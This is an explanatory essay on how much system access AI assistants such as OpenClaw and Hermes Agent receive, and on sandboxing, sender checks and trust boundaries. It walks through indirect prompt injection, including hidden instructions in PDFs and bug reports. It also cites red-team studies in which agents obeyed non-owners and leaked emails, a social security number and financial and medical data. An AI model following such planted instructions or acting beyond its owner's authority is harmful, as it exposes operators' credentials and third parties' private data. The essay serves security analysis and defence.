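# Privilege and Isolation for AI Assistants with System-Level Tools

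## What does it mean to give an assistant root-equivalent access?

An AI assistant with system-level tools is a program that connects a large language model to a computer's command line, files and network, and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Its owner can message it while away from home and have it do work on a computer there. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant of this kind, gained more than 200,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026 (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 2026). Nous Research documents a similar always-on program for its assistant, Hermes Agent, in *Gateway Internals*.

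An assistant with system-level tools needs rights on the host, the computer where it runs. The operator, who installs and commands the assistant, has to decide how much access to give it. The easiest choice is to let it do whatever the operator can do. On many computers, that means full control of the machine. Engineers then call the assistant root-equivalent, after root, the account that has full control on Unix-like systems.

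### One request, from chat to operating system

Suppose an operator types "tidy my downloads and email me the invoices" into WhatsApp, one of the message channels through which people send the assistant instructions. The message arrives at the gateway, the always-on program that receives messages, checks senders, calls the model and carries out what the model requests. One gateway holds all of a host's messaging connections, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*. Suwansathit and colleagues trace what happens next in OpenClaw's code. An adapter for the messaging service checks the sender against an allowlist (a list of permitted senders), identifies the conversation the message belongs to, and queues the message.

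A component called the agent runtime then assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the text of any installed add-ons, the conversation so far and the new message. It sends this input to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a folder itself, but it can produce a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software run a command or read a file. The runtime intercepts the request, executes it and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The model then produces its next output from the longer text. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* gives this loop in a few lines of pseudocode. The loop repeats until the model answers in plain text, which becomes the reply in the chat. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the bookkeeping stages around the loop as intake,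 streaming and persistence (saving the session).

Handling the invoices takes several turns of this loop. The first tool call lists the downloads folder and returns the file names as text. A name like "scan_0041.pdf" doesn't identify a file as an invoice, so further calls open the files and add their contents to the model's input. Other commands then sort the files into folders, and a final call attaches the invoices to an email.

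The operating system carries out each of these calls. OpenClaw can run commands inside a sandbox, an environment that externally limits what a program can reach. Without one, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, the calls run directly on the host's shell, the program that interprets typed commands, with full access to files and processes. This is called host execution. The operating system does not receive the preceding chat. When a program tries to delete a file, the system checks whether the account the program runs under may delete it, not whether anyone wanted it deleted.

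### Accounts, root, and rights that lead to root

On Linux and macOS, every running program belongs to a user account, and every file has a record of which accounts may read or change it. The system skips nearly all permission checks for the root account, so a program running as root can read everybody's files, replace parts of the operating system and erase the logs that would have shown what it did.

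An assistant can have root-equivalent access without running as root. The command "sudo" lets an approved user run another command as root, normally after typing a password. On many rented cloud servers the default account needs no password for this, so an assistant running under that account can run a command as root by putting "sudo" in front of it.

Control of Docker is a less obvious case. Docker runs programs in containers, which are walled-off environments with their own view of files and network. A background program, the Docker daemon, creates the containers and runs as root unless the administrator opts for a rootless mode. Members of the "docker" user group can control the daemon without sudo, and Docker warns that this membership "grants root-level privileges". A member can have the daemon start a container with the host's entire file system attached as a folder. The daemon allows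 this by design, so it requires no software flaw or stolen password. As Docker explains, a program in that container can then alter any file on the host without restriction, and those files include the ones that determine who can become root. An operator who adds the assistant's account to the group so that it can start a test database has made the account root-equivalent, probably without meaning to.

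Requiring a password protects less than one might expect. Docker describes a setup in which the user types a group password to open a shell with Docker access, but warns that this will not contain malicious code running under that user's account. Such code can change the user's shell configuration or scripts and gain the access when the user next types the password. The same attack also works against sudo. It is therefore safer to treat an assistant as root-equivalent whenever it shares an account with somebody who administers the machine, even if it never learns the password.

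### What an ordinary account already reaches

On a personal computer, going from an ordinary account to root matters less than the name suggests. Unix permissions keep users away from each other's files and from the system, but they do little to protect a user from the programs that user runs. A typical laptop owner's home folder holds documents, photographs, often years of mail, cryptographic keys for logging in to other servers, and the browser's session cookies, which keep the owner signed in to a bank or a mail provider. A program running under the owner's account can read most of this without special rights. macOS does ask before a program opens certain folders, and some browsers encrypt their cookies, but operators tend to grant such permissions when an assistant needs them.

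*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations and which it therefore holds accountable. An assistant running under its operator's account is the same principal as the operator, so neither the operating system nor anyone who reads the logs afterwards can tell which of them deleted a file.

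Root would give an assistant access to the other accounts on the machine and better ways to hide. On a laptop with one user, an unprivileged assistant can already reach most of what is worth stealing. A root-equivalent assistant on a newly rented server that holds no data and no keys to other systems may reach less of value than an unprivileged assistant on its owner's laptop.

### Least privilege

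The standard advice against all this dates from the 1970s. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer listed a set of design principles in 1974, based on his work on Multics, an early multi-user system, and expanded the list with Michael Schroeder the next year. One of them is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit if a privilege is misused.

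To handle the invoice request, the assistant needs only to read and rearrange one folder and send one email to one address. The operator's account also gives it every other permission that account has.

It is hard to grant an assistant only the small set of permissions it needs, because nobody knows that set in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an assistant with an Android app, whose developer builds it for a fixed purpose and can declare its permissions at installation. An assistant's task is given in everyday language and changes from one message to the next. For example, a user might ask an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track work. The matching policy would let the agent visit that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else. If the user then asks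 for a summary of the issue, that policy no longer fits. The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards context the user may still want. It could instead keep the context and revise the policy, but by then the context contains text from strangers. More access makes the agent better at its tasks, and Christodorescu and colleagues see no policy that avoids this trade-off between usefulness and security, so somebody has to decide the balance each time.

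### The confused deputy

Excess rights are harmless as long as a program uses them only as its owner intends. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how that can fail without a break-in or faulty code. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so they gave it a licence to write any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing records were lost.

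Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious repairs. Refusing all names in that directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and refusing only the billing file by name would leave the next sensitive file exposed. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from its installers, and had no way to state which it was using for a given write. The engineers added a system call for switching between the two, but soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The customer would then hand over a token instead of a name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

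An assistant is in the compiler's position, but with a further handicap. The compiler received its built-in instructions and the customer's file name by separate routes, while a language model receives everything in one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because databases treat commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps the two apart. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and thinks there is a good chance that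 the problem will never be completely fixed.

The resulting attack is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. One of the PDFs in the downloads folder might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, to send the operator's server keys to a certain address. The attacker has no account on the host and isn't on the allowlist, but the instruction still enters the model's input alongside the operator's request. If the model follows it in its next tool call, that call runs with the operator's rights.

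A blanket ban on following instructions found in documents would break the assistant. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's manual is also outside text that changes what an agent does, and that an agent summarising one issue may rightly decide to read a second issue that the first depends on. They distinguish harmful instructions by where they came from and how far they shift the task. David C relays a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes somebody's text should drop to that person's privileges. This is close to Hardy's switch between authorities, but it would block the invoice request, because the assistant must read strangers' documents and send mail in the same job, and the strangers have no right to send mail from this account.

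### Two designs

A trust boundary is a line where software must check a request because the two sides should not be trusted equally. The invoice request crosses one when it enters the gateway, where the adapter checks the sender. The two designs differ in whether they put a second boundary between the model and the host.

The first design restricts who can message the assistant and accepts that any message that gets through may command the whole machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this design clearly. One gateway serves one operator, or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message the assistant shares its authority over the tools. By default, commands run on the host without an approval prompt (a request that a person allow or refuse an action first), and the developers call this intentional. In their experience, most failures are cases where "someone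 messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They therefore decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and consider the model last, assuming that people can manipulate it. OpenClaw also offers sandboxing, so an operator can partly depart from this design without switching products.

The second design assumes that the model will sooner or later be misled or make a mistake, so it places the boundary around the model's tools. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing body of work that treats the model as untrusted, or at best as right only with some probability, and uses ordinary deterministic software to limit what its tool calls can do. A container, a virtual machine or a network traffic filter can enforce these limits, which apply equally to commands from the rightful operator and from a poisoned PDF. The goal is an old one, and Saltzer and Schroeder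 already used the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release that data.

The two can be compared on convenience, blast radius and usefulness. Convenience covers the work of setting the assistant up and the interruptions afterwards, including every approval prompt a person has to answer. Blast radius is everything an attacker or an error could read, change or destroy through the assistant, regardless of how likely that is. For prompt injection, David C suggests picturing the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Usefulness is how much of the legitimate work the assistant completes, and it is reduced by each false denial, where a security control blocks a legitimate action.

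An assistant that asks before every command can be useful but inconvenient, because it may finish all its work and still exhaust its owner. One in a tight sandbox may never interrupt anyone but leave half the work undone. If the sandbox exposes only the downloads folder and a mail tool that can write only to the operator, malicious instructions hidden in a PDF can reach very little data and can't email it to an attacker. The operator won't notice the restriction until the assistant needs a file stored elsewhere, such as an invoice on the desktop.

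## How does a design that trusts the message channel work?

OpenClaw's developers place most of their checks between the sender and the model. A message that passes them reaches an assistant that, by default, can run any command its account permits. OpenClaw therefore treats each gateway as a single trust boundary, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate user accounts or on separate machines.

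### Reaching the gateway

Besides the messaging services, the gateway has its own network port, which the control panel, command-line tools and phone apps use. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the port on a regular installation listens only on loopback, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. But the official container images listen on an exposed address by default, and the developers tell operators to add authentication.

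A program that connects to the port either identifies itself with a token, password or device identity, or comes through a trusted proxy (a web server that has already identified the user). Once the program is authenticated, the gateway treats it as a trusted operator. Named roles can limit what each teammate's connection may do, but the developers describe these roles as guardrails for people who cooperate and don't claim they can keep hostile users apart.

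A proxy on the gateway's own machine makes traffic from the internet look local. Proxies normally add headers that give the original client's address. If a connection has these headers but comes from an address that the operator has not listed as a proxy, OpenClaw does not treat it as local, and rejects it if authentication is off.

The gateway can also command other devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes. To add a phone, the operator creates a setup code in the control panel and scans it with the app. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code carries a single-use token that expires after ten minutes. The developers advise treating the code like a password until it expires. The phone receives full operator access by default, including administrative rights, if the connection is encrypted, and reduced access if it connects over an unencrypted link on the local network. After pairing, the gateway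 treats actions on that device as the operator's own.

### Direct messages

Most people reach the assistant through a chat app, where the gateway has to decide what to do with a message from somebody it doesn't know. OpenClaw has four policies for this. The third-party OpenClaw Playbook explains them in terms close to these:

| Policy | Treatment of direct messages |
|---|---|
| Pairing | An unknown sender gets a code, and the gateway ignores the message until the operator approves the sender. |
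| Allowlist | The gateway accepts only senders whom the operator has entered in advance. |
| Open | The gateway accepts anyone, provided the allowlist contains the wildcard "*". |
| Disabled | The gateway ignores all direct messages. |

Most chat channels use pairing by default. The pairing code has eight upper-case characters and leaves out 0, O, 1 and I because people confuse them. It expires after an hour. The bot sends a code only when it creates a new request, so a stranger who keeps messaging gets roughly one an hour. Each channel account holds at most three pending requests, and the gateway ignores new requests until one expires or the operator approves one. This limit keeps strangers from flooding the queue, but three strangers can fill it and keep a legitimate user waiting.

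The sender passes the code to the operator, who grants access by entering it on the gateway's side or by approving the matching request in the control panel after looking at the sender's ID. An attacker therefore gains nothing by guessing a code, but can gain a great deal by persuading the operator to approve the wrong one.

Approval covers only direct messages, not groups. However, OpenClaw also has a separate command owner role, whose holder can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. If no owner exists yet, approving a sender from the command line automatically makes that sender the owner. The control panel offers the same promotion as a checkbox. An operator who sets up the assistant from a terminal and approves a friend first therefore makes that friend the administrator. Later approvals don't add owners.

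The open policy requires a wildcard in the allowlist so that an operator can't expose the assistant to everyone by changing a single setting. If the operator switches the policy to open while the allowlist still names particular people, OpenClaw continues to admit only those people.

The gateway keeps its approved senders in a database in the operator's home folder. The developers call the file sensitive because it controls access, and they treat anyone who can change the gateway's stored state as a trusted operator. With host execution, the assistant's commands normally run under an account that can write to this database. A hijacked assistant could then add the attacker to the approved senders, so the check that is supposed to protect the model also depends on the model not altering the list.

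### Groups, and text that comes along with a request

Group access also uses an allowlist, usually with a mention gate that makes the assistant respond only to messages that mention it. The gate keeps the assistant from joining every conversation, but it adds little protection against a hostile member, who can mention the assistant too. A few workspace channels, such as ClickClack, trust everyone in the workspace by default.

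An allowlist controls who can trigger the assistant but doesn't, by itself, control whose words the model receives. OpenClaw treats these separately, as trigger authorization and context visibility. Suppose a stranger posts a long message in a thread, and an approved colleague replies by asking the assistant to summarise it. The stranger could not have triggered the assistant, but under the default setting the quoted text and thread history go into the model's input unchanged. The operator can choose a stricter setting that removes text from people outside the allowlist, but the colleague would then get no summary. A third setting makes an exception for one explicitly quoted reply.

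### Session keys

After accepting a message, the gateway uses a label called a session key to identify the conversation the message continues and load its stored history. The key does not determine what the sender may do, and OpenClaw lists the belief that it does as a common misreading of its design.

Operators can give each sender a separate session, which keeps one person's chat out of another's context. This doesn't make the chats private, because by default an assistant outside a sandbox can list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. If Anna and Ben share a gateway, Ben can ask the assistant what Anna discussed with it yesterday, and its tools allow it to look. Operators can narrow this access in the settings, but the transcripts are also stored on disk as ordinary files, and any program that can read the gateway's folder can read them.

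### What an accepted message can do

By default, commands on the host run with security set to "full", so they need not match an allowlist, and asking set to "off", so no approval prompt appears. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* states that "full" grants no elevated access. Commands can do only what the operating system allows the account to do. A sandbox, by contrast, denies commands by default until the operator permits them.

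The developers call this setting intentional. Their reasoning assumes a single trusted operator, who would otherwise have to answer prompts about work they had just requested. In OpenClaw's blog post *Safer Than YOLO* ("YOLO" is the project's nickname for the no-prompt mode), they say the mode makes host commands fast, and they describe strict asking as noisy for busy agents. They also concede that the mode is "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use", and that it suits environments that are already trusted or externally sandboxed. They introduce an optional mode in which a second model reviews commands outside the allowlist, but leave the default unchanged.

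The consequences are more serious when several people share one assistant. The same gateway makes tool calls for all of them, with the same credentials and usually under the same system account, so a junior colleague's requests run with the same rights as the owner's. An intern who is allowed to ask the assistant about meeting times can also ask it to print the server keys, and only a refusal by the model would prevent it from doing so.

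OpenClaw's developers describe this risk for a Slack workspace where everyone can message the bot. Any permitted sender can make the assistant run commands, and can potentially use it to extract any files and credentials it holds. The developers consider a shared assistant acceptable if all its users belong to one trusted team and use it only for business. They recommend running it on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own system user and browser profile, and keeping personal Apple, Google and password-manager accounts off it. Since a release in February 2026, OpenClaw's built-in security audit has also flagged installations that several users appear to share.

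### Identity first, scope next, model last

The developers decide on identity first, scope second and the model last. Pairing and allowlists determine who can message the assistant, while group rules, tool permissions, sandboxing and device permissions determine what it can do and where.

This order puts the more predictable controls first. Software that checks a sender's ID against a list or blocks a forbidden tool gives the same result every time. A model may refuse a malicious request and later follow a rephrased version of it. An operator who starts by choosing a more cautious model is therefore relying on the least predictable part of the system.

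The default installation follows the order only halfway, because it is strict about identity but leaves the scope of commands as wide as the account allows. The developers advise operators to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence, and they publish a hardened configuration for this purpose. That configuration keeps the gateway on loopback behind a token, separates direct messages by sender, requires a mention in groups, denies all commands, and turns off the tools for files and automation. A manipulated model can do far less under these settings, but the assistant also can't sort the downloads folder or open an invoice until the operator from the earlier example turns the relevant tools back on.

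### What the project declines to treat as a vulnerability

OpenClaw publishes a list of security findings that it normally closes without action, and nearly all of them follow from the single trust boundary.

The most important entry covers prompt injection. The project does not count it as a vulnerability when an attacker gets the model to follow malicious text without bypassing authentication, a tool policy or a sandbox. It also excludes reports that assume hostile users on one gateway, complaints that one operator can read another's chat history, and claims that a session key fails to authorise its user. If a report shows only that the model reads quoted text from people outside the allowlist, the project treats it as a hardening issue rather than a vulnerability.

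Some entries answer more specific suspicions, such as that automatic approval of new devices is unsafe. By default, the gateway can approve a new device after connecting to it over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines. It reads the device's cryptographic identity over that connection and approves the device only if the identity exactly matches the pending request. The matching key must already be under the operator's account on a machine the operator controls. The developers are pointing to a real check that someone skimming the settings could miss.

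The entry on prompt injection is harder to accept. In the earlier example of the invoice with hidden instructions, the operator is on the allowlist, host execution is on, and the assistant has permission to read files and send mail. If the assistant emails the server keys to a stranger, every component has worked as documented, so there is no bypass to report even though the keys have leaked.

I think the developers take such cases seriously, since they tell operators to assume manipulation and limit the damage it can do. No patch to the gateway could make a model immune to hostile text, and if the project accepted each successful injection as a bug, it would keep getting reports it could not close. But under the default settings, the policy makes operators responsible for protecting against poisoned documents.

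### Two accounts of the default command policy

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter OpenClaw in *CLAWSBENCH*, a benchmark that tests assistants on simulated email, calendar, document, file-storage and Slack services. They analysed OpenClaw's source code to explain some of the results. In their account, OpenClaw denies commands in a sandbox by default and permits only six commands on the host. Approvals for anything else expire after 30 minutes. They also report that OpenClaw has no equivalent of a mode that approves everything automatically, which is hard to reconcile with a default of never asking for approval.

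The likely explanation is a change of version. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.4.2 list a change that makes host commands default to full security with asking off. The copy of *Exec approvals* that shipped with version 2026.5.7 gives this as the default unless the operator tightens it. The newer copy, which mentions a change in version 2026.8.1, gives the same default.

Li and colleagues recorded their reference data from the real services between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of their test runs. OpenClaw's version numbers follow the calendar, so 2026.4.2 suggests an early April release, and some of the runs may have taken place after the default changed. But their description fits the earlier default, so they probably analysed a release from before 2026.4.2.

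Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model and the benchmark's full set of added instructions, the researchers recorded unsafe actions in 23% of safety trials on OpenClaw and 33% on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. They attribute the gap to OpenClaw's stricter design, in which the software denies a command unless a rule permits it. Later versions of OpenClaw do not use that command policy by default, so the lower figure may not apply to operators who keep the default settings.

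### Hermes Agent

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* starts from a similar position. It describes a personal agent for one operator and treats all callers on an allowlist as equally trusted. Session identifiers route messages but do not authorise anything. An operator who wants to give callers different rights should run separate agents with separate allowlists. An adapter that exposes the agent to a network must refuse all work until the operator has set an allowlist, and Nous Research treats any code that lets callers in without one as a security bug.

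The two projects differ more in what they call a boundary. Nous Research says that "the only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system". It does not count its own approval prompts, filters for secrets in the output or tool allowlists as boundaries. These all run inside the agent's process and inspect text that an attacker may have influenced. Command filters are also weak because a shell is a full programming language, with endless ways to write the same destructive command. Nous Research thinks these filters catch mistakes by a cooperative model, and it closes reports of bypasses much as OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection.

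That wording comes from a third-party mirror of the policy, but Nous Research makes the same distinction on its own site. Its *Secure Hermes on a Work Machine* describes rules that block particular commands as a guardrail against an "honest-but-wrong agent", and recommends an isolated backend for readers who need containment. The company hasn't always been so careful with its terms. The April version of its *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026), also on a mirror, said that the system protects the operator from the model's actions. Nous Research's *Security* still introduces command approval as one of the product's security boundaries, although the later policy expressly says it is not one.

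Hermes Agent also runs commands directly on the host by default. Its approval system is more active than OpenClaw's. It compares each command with a list of dangerous patterns, and a second model approves or denies any match or refers it to the user. A few catastrophic commands, such as erasing the whole file system, stay blocked even if the user turns approvals off. Hermes Agent skips the pattern check in containers, because Nous Research treats the container as the security boundary.

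According to Nous Research's policy, anyone who runs the default backend while the agent reads material from outside the operator's control, such as the open web or inbound email, is "operating outside the supported security posture". For such material, Nous Research supports wrapping the entire agent in a sandbox. Even an ordinary request to collect invoices from the inbox falls in this category, including when only the operator can message the agent.

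### The argument for root-equivalence

Neither project sets out a formal argument for giving an assistant the operator's full rights. The best case that I can assemble from their positions runs as follows:

1. The operator already holds every right that the assistant will use, so installing it creates no new authority on the host. *This holds by construction if the assistant runs under the operator's own account.*
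2. Checks inside the assistant's process are leaky, so they cannot contain a model that an attacker controls. *This is partly a matter of logic, but how often the checks fail in practice depends on evidence.*
3. Broad access is what makes the assistant useful, because nobody knows in advance which files and programs a request will need. *This depends on evidence.*
4. Most serious failures begin with the wrong person giving an order, and checks on senders prevent most of these. *This depends on evidence.*
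5. A single operator should therefore guard the message channel closely and let the assistant use the operator's full rights.

The assistant uses only rights the operator already had, but installing it adds ways to exercise them. Before the installation, someone who picked up the operator's unlocked phone could read the messages on it. Afterwards, the same person can also run commands on the computer at home. Legitimate permissions can still lead to damage, as they did with Hardy's compiler.

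The claim about leaky checks has good support. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that their approval system doesn't model every way an interpreter can load code. NVIDIA makes a more general argument about harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools. It argues that a layer users can modify cannot reliably enforce controls against its own modification. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it makes a sandbox for agents, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product.

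If controls inside the process leak, that is a reason not to rely on approval prompts, but it is no reason to prefer host execution to a sandbox. An operator could move the controls outside the process instead of giving up on them. Nous Research draws that conclusion from the same premise, and OpenClaw itself recommends sandboxing and host isolation to anyone who needs a strong boundary.

OpenClaw's trust model states that most failures come from people simply messaging the bot, but it bases this on the developers' experience and gives no counts. Even if they are right about past failures, messages would account for a smaller share for an assistant that mostly reads web pages and strangers' email, because an attacker could use that content without access to the message channel.

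The main remaining argument for host execution is its usefulness. Its larger blast radius is justified only if confinement would block a good deal of legitimate work. The invoice request alone doesn't justify it, since a small sandbox would handle most of that request.

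## Can a message channel be trusted that far?

A design that guards the message channel can fail in two ways. The gateway can mistake a stranger's message for the operator's, or the assistant can open a document in which someone else has planted instructions, even when the sender is genuine. Better sender checks would help only with the first failure, because whoever planted the instructions never has to message the assistant.

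### When the gateway gets the sender wrong

OpenClaw's security advisories, notices that each describe a security flaw and rate its severity, offer a good deal of evidence about mistaken identity. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed before the end of that month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more by mid-April.

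The researchers classified the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw. They also mapped each part to the stages of an attack at which someone could exploit it, such as gaining entry, stealing credentials or acquiring higher privileges. For selected cases they compared the code before and after the fix.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
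| Message channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 77 | 16.4% |
| Dispatch of tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 11 | 2.3% |
| Three other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway and the channels, which are supposed to keep strangers out, account for just over half of the advisories. The gateway also has the most advisories rated critical (7) or high (47).

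Suwansathit and colleagues looked more closely at 35 channel advisories from a February snapshot. In 13 of them, the software checked the allowlist against something the sender could change. Messaging services usually give each user a permanent identifier and let the user pick a display name or username. OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk adapter accepted either the identifier or the display name, so a user could pass the check by adopting the display name of somebody on the list. Telegram users can also give up their usernames. If a trusted contact did so, the next person to claim the name would gain access to the assistant, perhaps without knowing it.

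OpenClaw's automated tests for Telegram checked that matching by username worked, and the developers treated a pass as proof of a working feature. The fix deleted the comparison and reversed the test. The developers also had to supply a repair tool that looked up the permanent number behind each username, because existing allowlists would otherwise have stopped working. Adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and others had the same error. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the lack of a shared identity check, which left each adapter's author to decide alone which field to compare.

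OpenClaw still lets operators turn name matching back on for several services, including Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. The settings have "dangerously" in their names, and the built-in security audit flags them.

Another ten advisories concern webhooks, the requests a messaging service uses to deliver new messages to the gateway. The service can sign these requests, but some adapters skipped the signature check, often because they exempted traffic that came through a local proxy. An adapter that skips the check cannot verify that the service sent the message. The last twelve advisories cover adapters that leaked credentials into logs or passed unfiltered content to the model.

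Flaws in OpenClaw's gateway could have let an attacker become an authenticated operator by getting the model to read hostile text. If the text led the model to make a particular tool call, OpenClaw could send its own access token to an outside server, and anyone who held the token could then change which commands the host would accept. OpenClaw's developers have since blocked this attack.

### What the advisory counts cannot show

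Advisories accumulate where researchers look, so a category's rank by number of advisories is weak evidence of how vulnerable that part is. The ranking changed considerably in two months. In the February snapshot of 190 advisories, command policy was the largest category, with 46 (24%). By April its count had risen to 77, but its share had fallen to 16% because people had filed even more reports about the gateway and the channels.

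The counts also depend on how people divide up the flaws. One mistake about usernames produced 13 advisories because OpenClaw has many adapters, and a project with a single adapter might have had only one advisory. Suwansathit and colleagues give no rule for which reports to include, and they don't report whether two people classifying the same advisory would agree.

An advisory records that a flaw existed, even if nobody ever exploited it, so the figures also don't measure how often attacks occur. An operator who installs updates promptly may never have been exposed to most of these flaws.

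The low count for the model's input, 11 advisories, is especially easy to misread because it is almost no evidence of how often hostile content succeeds. OpenClaw normally closes reports of prompt injection unless the injection also bypasses another control, so most successful injections would never become advisories.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that careful engineering can largely solve the problem of mistaken identity. OpenClaw's sender checks failed repeatedly in 2026, for reasons that the messaging services' own documentation would have revealed. Most of the channel fixes in the study removed code and needed no new technology.

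### Known senders who are not the owner

A gateway can also identify a sender correctly, admit them, and leave the model to decide what they may ask for. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested how well models make that decision. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines with email, Discord chat and unrestricted shell access. Four used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could message it too. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

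The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners. One researcher asked the two Claude agents to run shell commands, list and transfer files, and disclose emails, and they did most of this without consulting their owner. They mainly refused requests that looked obviously suspicious. One declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

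Indirect requests worked better than blunt ones. A researcher told a Kimi agent that a deadline was close and asked for a table of recent emails, supposedly to speed up the search for a problem. The agent returned 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when someone asked for the whole email, it handed over the number along with bank and medical details.

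Shapira and colleagues also describe unsuccessful attempts, including a malicious broadcast to the agents and a request for help with forging email. They set out to show that agents can fail in these ways and did not try to estimate how often they do. "Most requests" therefore describes what happened to one group of people who were trying to cause trouble.

OpenClaw's developers could fairly reply that they don't support this set-up, since they tell operators that everyone who can message an assistant shares its authority. The study suggests that operators should take that warning literally, though it doesn't reveal a defect in the gateway. If the intern in the earlier example asks for the server keys, the model's judgement about whom to answer is poor protection.

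### A genuine sender and a hostile document

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the sender check worked as intended but made no difference. In 2025 the researchers, who work at IBM Research, tested a commercial assistant that analyses bug reports on GitHub. Only someone with rights over a project could start the assistant, by attaching a label to a report, but anyone could write a report on a public project.

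An outsider could put instructions in a bug report and wait for the project's owner to label it. The testers also found ways to hide the instructions from the page people see while leaving them in the raw text the assistant reads, so the owner would approve a report that looked harmless. Hidden instructions undermine the developers' reasoning that an owner who labels a report consents to everything the assistant does next, because the owner can't see everything the assistant will read.

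In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often hostile content succeeds when an assistant has powerful tools. Their test system, GrantBox, connects models to 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email, files and personal data. A language model wrote 100 legitimate requests, which need an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. It then reworded the malicious requests to give each a plausible reason. GrantBox inserts the malicious requests into outside content an agent encounters while working, and runs everything in a resettable container.

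The tests covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Each model faced 500 attacks as a ReAct agent, which chooses its next tool after seeing the last result, and 500 as a Plan-and-Execute agent, which writes a complete plan before it starts.

| Model | Attack success, ReAct | Attack success, Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
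| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Planning first helped three of the four models, probably because an inserted request is easier to recognise when it doesn't fit an existing plan. Zhang and colleagues note that planning first also makes an agent less able to cope with surprises. It would work badly for the invoice request, since the assistant can't know what to do with a file until it has opened it.

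In most tests, attacks that tampered with a workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, succeeded most often. Models were more likely to resist disrupting servers or destroying data, and sometimes asked for confirmation. They were usually less cautious about stealing data than an operator might want. Data theft succeeded against GPT-5 in 91% of cases in ReAct mode and 72% in planning mode.

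These figures are for models without added defences, and the researchers designed the attacks to be persuasive. The paper also doesn't explain how they judged whether an attack had succeeded. GrantBox is good evidence that an unprotected model with real privileges is easy to hijack, but its averages don't predict results for a current product with safeguards.

### Newer models and their test results

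Companies have trained more recent models to resist injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, includes a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

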